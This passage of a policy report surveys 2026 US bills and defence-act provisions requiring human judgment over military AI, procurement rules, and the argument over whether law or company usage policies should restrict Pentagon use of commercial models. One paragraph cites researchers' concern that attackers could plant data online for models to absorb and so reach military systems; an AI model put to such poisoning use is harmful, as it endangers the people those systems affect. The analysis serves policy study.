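- Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. The Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) lists three bans: on firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, on using AI to spy on Americans, and on using it to launch nuclear weapons.
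- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would also ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, Liang reports.
- Senator Mark Kelly introduced the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) on 4 June. It would set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force.
- Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the bill with the reliability threshold on 8 June. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) connects it to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies that insisted on safeguards.
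- Beyer's bipartisan House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, followed on 17 July. For its first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt.

The five-year rule in Beyer's bill is probably the most useful idea in the list. It covers decision-support systems, which the Geneva definition and the Pentagon's directive both leave out, and it requires something an inspector could check afterwards. It would slow down targeting in Maven considerably, so the Pentagon would presumably oppose it. The rest of the bill is looser. It covers "intentionally lethal" uses and accepts human oversight, human approval or a person in the loop, so supervision alone might be enough. The word "intentionally" also brings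 back a line based on lethality, with the customer's intention as the test.

The proposals that have advanced furthest are in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. Its text largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes much of Kelly's, Liang reports, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It would require:

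- "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in the Pentagon's directive
- a way for operators to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target
- a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- a person's decision for any launch of a nuclear weapon

The records would make the biggest practical difference. Suppliers mostly can't see how an army uses their models, but an inspector or a congressional committee with access to the records could find out whether a model proposed a target and what the officer did next. The Pentagon would hold the records, though, so somebody would have to demand them.

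The House text is less detailed. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and requires it to identify the commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. The two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

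### Procurement rules and the call to keep commercial models out

Congress can also regulate what the Pentagon buys. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing AI models, including their compliance with ethical principles. Basumallik and colleagues note that the framework is not due until June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems not until January 2028. Models with fewer than 500 users in a year do not count as major systems, so a powerful model used by a small targeting cell could fall outside the requirement.

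The executive branch has been moving in the opposite direction. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that gave Hegseth 120 days to revise procurement so that the Pentagon can adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. The draft clause from the General Services Administration goes further. It would forbid refusals based on a supplier's own policies, so procurement law would restrict the usage policy rather than the army.

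Researchers at the AI Now Institute want a separation at the point of purchase. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker focused on intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and concluded that it may be necessary to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies sell to everyone. Their reasons are mainly about security. Developers train these models on huge amounts of public data, including personal information that an adversary could use to find people. An attacker can also plant data on the public internet for a model to absorb, and so reach military systems that use the model.

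This proposal does well on some of the four questions. A buyer knows which model it is buying, and nobody has to guess what each request is for. The rule would have kept Claude out of Maven. But an army would have to train its own models, which would probably be weaker than commercial ones, and an officer with a worse tool may make more mistakes about who is a civilian. The separation would also be hard to maintain while the Pentagon keeps adding functions to Maven and gives commercial models to 3 million users for ordinary work, because somebody would eventually paste an intelligence report into one of those models.

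### Whether law would be stricter

The usual objection to all these proposals is that public law is slow and may permit more than the companies would, and there is evidence for both points. Claude and other models were being used to fight a war before any of the five bills existed, and developers release new models many times a year. The Pentagon can also change its own rules faster than Congress can write new ones. Trump's June memorandum, for example, gave Hegseth only 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons.

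The official description of the Coons–Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), says that it would set policy on "maximizing autonomy", and the committee's version urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee's text bans lethal force only where it lacks "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This would write into law the flexible standard that the Pentagon already applies to itself. Anthropic wanted a stricter ban, under which a person would have had to make each decision.

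Slotkin's office describes her bill as a ban on killing without human authorization, but the text quoted by Responsible Statecraft forbids killing without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That is a weaker requirement, because a commander might satisfy it hours before the weapon chose its target. González told the outlet that it was "misleading" to suggest that Gillibrand's similar bill would prohibit the military's use of AI. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also see important gaps in how the Senate's proposals protect civilians.

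The Senate text also doesn't address waivers. The Pentagon can skip its normal review of an autonomous weapon when it sees an "urgent military need", but must then tell Congress within 30 days. Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether this exception would still apply under the new rules.

The companies' record, however, is a weak argument for leaving the matter to them. Google and OpenAI loosened their rules though no law required it, and Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions before it refused to drop the last two. Tillipman points out that contracts bind only the parties who sign them, whereas a statute binds the Pentagon whichever model it uses. If Congress required a person to approve every strike, Anthropic could not lose a contract to a competitor for insisting on it.

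Law and company rules can also coexist, with the law setting minimum restrictions and suppliers free to refuse more uses. This depends on protecting suppliers that refuse. The Internet Governance Project argues for legal frameworks that shield companies from retaliation when they resist unreasonable demands, because a company with principles otherwise loses the business to one without them. The Senate provisions that Liang describes regulate weapons and their testing, and none offers this protection. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that trains its models to refuse something the law allows could still be excluded as a supply chain risk.
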